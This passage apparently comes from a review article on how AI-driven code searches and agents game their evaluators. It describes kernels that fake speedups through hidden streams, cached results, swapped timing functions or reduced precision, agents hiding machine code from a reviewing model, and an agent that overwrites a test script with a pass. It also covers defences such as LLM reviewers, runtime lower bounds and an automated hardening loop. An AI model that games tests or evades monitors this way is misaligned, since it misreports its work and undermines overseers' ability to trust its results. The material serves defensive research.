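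| Family | How a kernel appears faster than it is | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Does its work in a stream or thread that the timer doesn't cover | Ban extra streams, count threads, wait for all work to finish |
| Stored results | Calculates the answer once and returns a saved copy in the timed runs | Random inputs, fresh copies of the inputs, changing memory addresses |
| Environment | Replaces the timing function, or calculates at lower precision than required | Check the timing function's memory address, tighten tolerances |

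The benchmark also clears the processor's cache before every timed run, so data left over from one run can't speed up the next. A language model reads each submission's source code before the submission runs. Some agents got around source review by hiding machine code in a long string of text.

The checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, including 259 for lower precision, 134 for altered timing functions, 100 for hidden streams and 67 for saved results. Lin and colleagues don't report how many exploits got through or how many legitimate kernels the checks rejected. The rejections for lower precision are the least clear-cut, since some problems don't need full precision and the rules allow less if the result is accurate enough.

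A physical limit provides a further check. However clever a kernel is, it has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, so its running time should be at least

*max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second)*

For one problem in the benchmark, this lower limit on runtime is 0.06 milliseconds. If a kernel's reported time is 0.01 milliseconds, someone should inspect it. Like an energy check on Sims's jumping creatures, the limit can catch cheating without anyone having to guess the method. But it misses moderate cheating, such as a kernel that takes 0.2 milliseconds but has a reported time of 0.1, which is still above the limit. A legitimate kernel can also occasionally run faster than the limit, because the calculation uses only the size of the data and ignores shortcuts that particular values allow.

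The defences also restrict honest programmers. The ban on extra streams rules out some legitimate optimizations, although Lin and colleagues expect little effect on the large kernels they care about. Their memory settings can disadvantage kernels written without PyTorch on problems that fill more than half of the processor's memory.

### Reviewing the set-up and the candidates

In the AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues tested, a language model reviews each experiment before the search starts, using a list of exploits the team has seen before. The user can also run the starting program in a sandbox and look at its score and a picture of its result. Both steps take little time and computation compared with a search that may run for several days and call a language model thousands of times.

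The reviewing model has to predict exploits from the scoring code because the search hasn't produced any yet, so it is likely to miss new kinds of exploit. One mathematician said that when the search seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well their tools work.

In Vesper, the search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged programs can't become parents. The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

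When the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of them in one set-up and 7.8% in another. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. Without a reviewer, the stronger model's searches produced scores above ten billion.

A one-line check would have caught those scores. The circles don't overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1. For a given total area, the radii have the largest sum when all the circles are the same size, which gives an upper limit of

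*√(26/π) ≈ 2.88*

The researchers themselves discarded every score above 3 from the runs without a reviewer. The best remaining packing in those runs scored 2.63599. With the reviewer, the best scores were 2.63599 and 2.63110, so there is no sign that reviewing improved the result. Reviewing also used part of the budget, and the search tested about a quarter fewer programs. Each set-up had only two runs, so small differences mean little.

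The paper warns that one inflated score can ruin a search, but these searches still found good packings. This may be because Vesper keeps five separate populations and picks 30% of parents from the lower-scoring programs. Inflated scores would probably have done more harm to a search that picked parents only from its top scorers.

Some exploits are simple enough for an ordinary program to catch, so a language model needs to review only the rest. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of check when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels, as described in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*. A program follows every name that the submitted code refers to, beginning where the code starts running. If it never reaches a custom kernel, the reward is zero. This catches a kernel that the model wrote but never called, but misses one in a branch that never runs or one that only adds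 zero to a result PyTorch has already calculated. GPT-5 then looks for exploits like these by reading the code.

Neither Tehrani and colleagues nor the Vesper paper gives error rates for the reviewer. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 tasks in which a similar judge had found an exploit, and the exploit was real in all 49. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%. They don't report a similar check of the solutions the judge accepted as honest, so its miss rate is unknown.

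### Attacking the evaluator first

Zhong and colleagues gave 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks to language models with instructions to cheat. The models managed it on 323 of them, or 16%. To repair such tasks automatically, the researchers built a loop of three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the test to block that exploit.
3. A solver does the task honestly. If its solution no longer passes, the loop discards the change.

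Like Hillis's parasites, which were evolving tests, the hacker adapts to its opponent. But the fixer can also change the rule for judging an answer, which the parasites could not do.

The researchers ran the loop on KernelBench with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then tested the result against attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some attackers received a description of a known exploit as a hint. The table shows how often each kind of submission passed:

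| Version of the test | Attacks with a hint | Attacks without a hint | Honest kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, unedited | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 13, unedited | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The unedited tests were useless because they also rejected every legitimate kernel. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver. That program never calls the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so the loop didn't detect a problem when the fixer blocked that function. After the loop had finished, the researchers showed the fixer a legitimate kernel that failed and asked it to relax the test as little as possible. They then applied the same changes to the tests from earlier rounds. The round 13 test remained effective after the changes, but the round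 5 test accepted most of the attacks again.

The results showing zero successful attacks are impressive but narrower than they look. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12, so a cheat that claimed a speedup of 3 counted as a failed attack. The researchers also collected the attacks once and rescored the same code against each version of the test. The attackers never saw the test or learned whether they had passed, whereas an evolutionary search gets a new score for every candidate.

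On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents carry out jobs on a computer, the loop helped less. The success rate of attacks fell from 50% to 39% with hints and from 39% to 17% without them. The tests also accepted fewer honest solutions, 65% instead of 76%. The most successful attack left a program running in the background that waited for the test script to appear and overwrote it with a line awarding a pass. It worked 87% of the time before the repairs and 73% afterwards. Better isolation would probably do more against this attack than further changes to the script, but many of these tasks concern the state of the machine itself, so they are hard to test elsewhere.

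The language-model calls for all the hardening runs and tests cost about $5,000, and the main KernelBench experiments used eight high-end graphics processors for about two days. Letting the hacker read the test's source code was one of the most useful parts of the method. When the hacker couldn't read the code and repairs weren't shared between tasks, the KernelBench loop stopped finding exploits after two rounds, but 52% of the attacks with hints still worked.

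### When selection uses the check

A search that throws out flagged candidates is maximizing a new score:

*f′(c) = f(c) if c passes the check, and 0 otherwise*

An exploit that the check misses keeps its full score, and the search returns it if that score is the highest. In the earlier example, 20 of the 2,500 programs are exploits. If a reviewer catches 95% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest programs, it discards about 50 honest programs and still has a 64% chance of missing at least one exploit.

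A reviewer that catches 95% of exploits will catch a smaller share over time, because the exploits it misses become parents and their children inherit whatever hid them. Ofria's test in Avida selected for organisms that played dead in the same way. A language model can adapt faster if its prompt includes the reviewer's reasons for rejecting earlier programs, since it can then write programs that avoid those objections.

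The problem is much smaller with a sound proof checker, provided the formal statement matches the intended one. The checker rejects every invalid proof, so the search can exploit it only if it has a bug. Every other safeguard here misses some exploits, and a longer search has more chances to find them.

Experimenters can keep one check out of the search and use it only on the final winner, as Huang and colleagues did with their 448 tasks. This works best if they use it once. Suppose the final check also misses 5% of exploits, and the experimenter reruns the search each time the winner fails. If every winner is an exploit, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first 14 will pass. By rerunning the search until a winner passes, the experimenter is selecting on the final check, even though it isn't in the scoring code.
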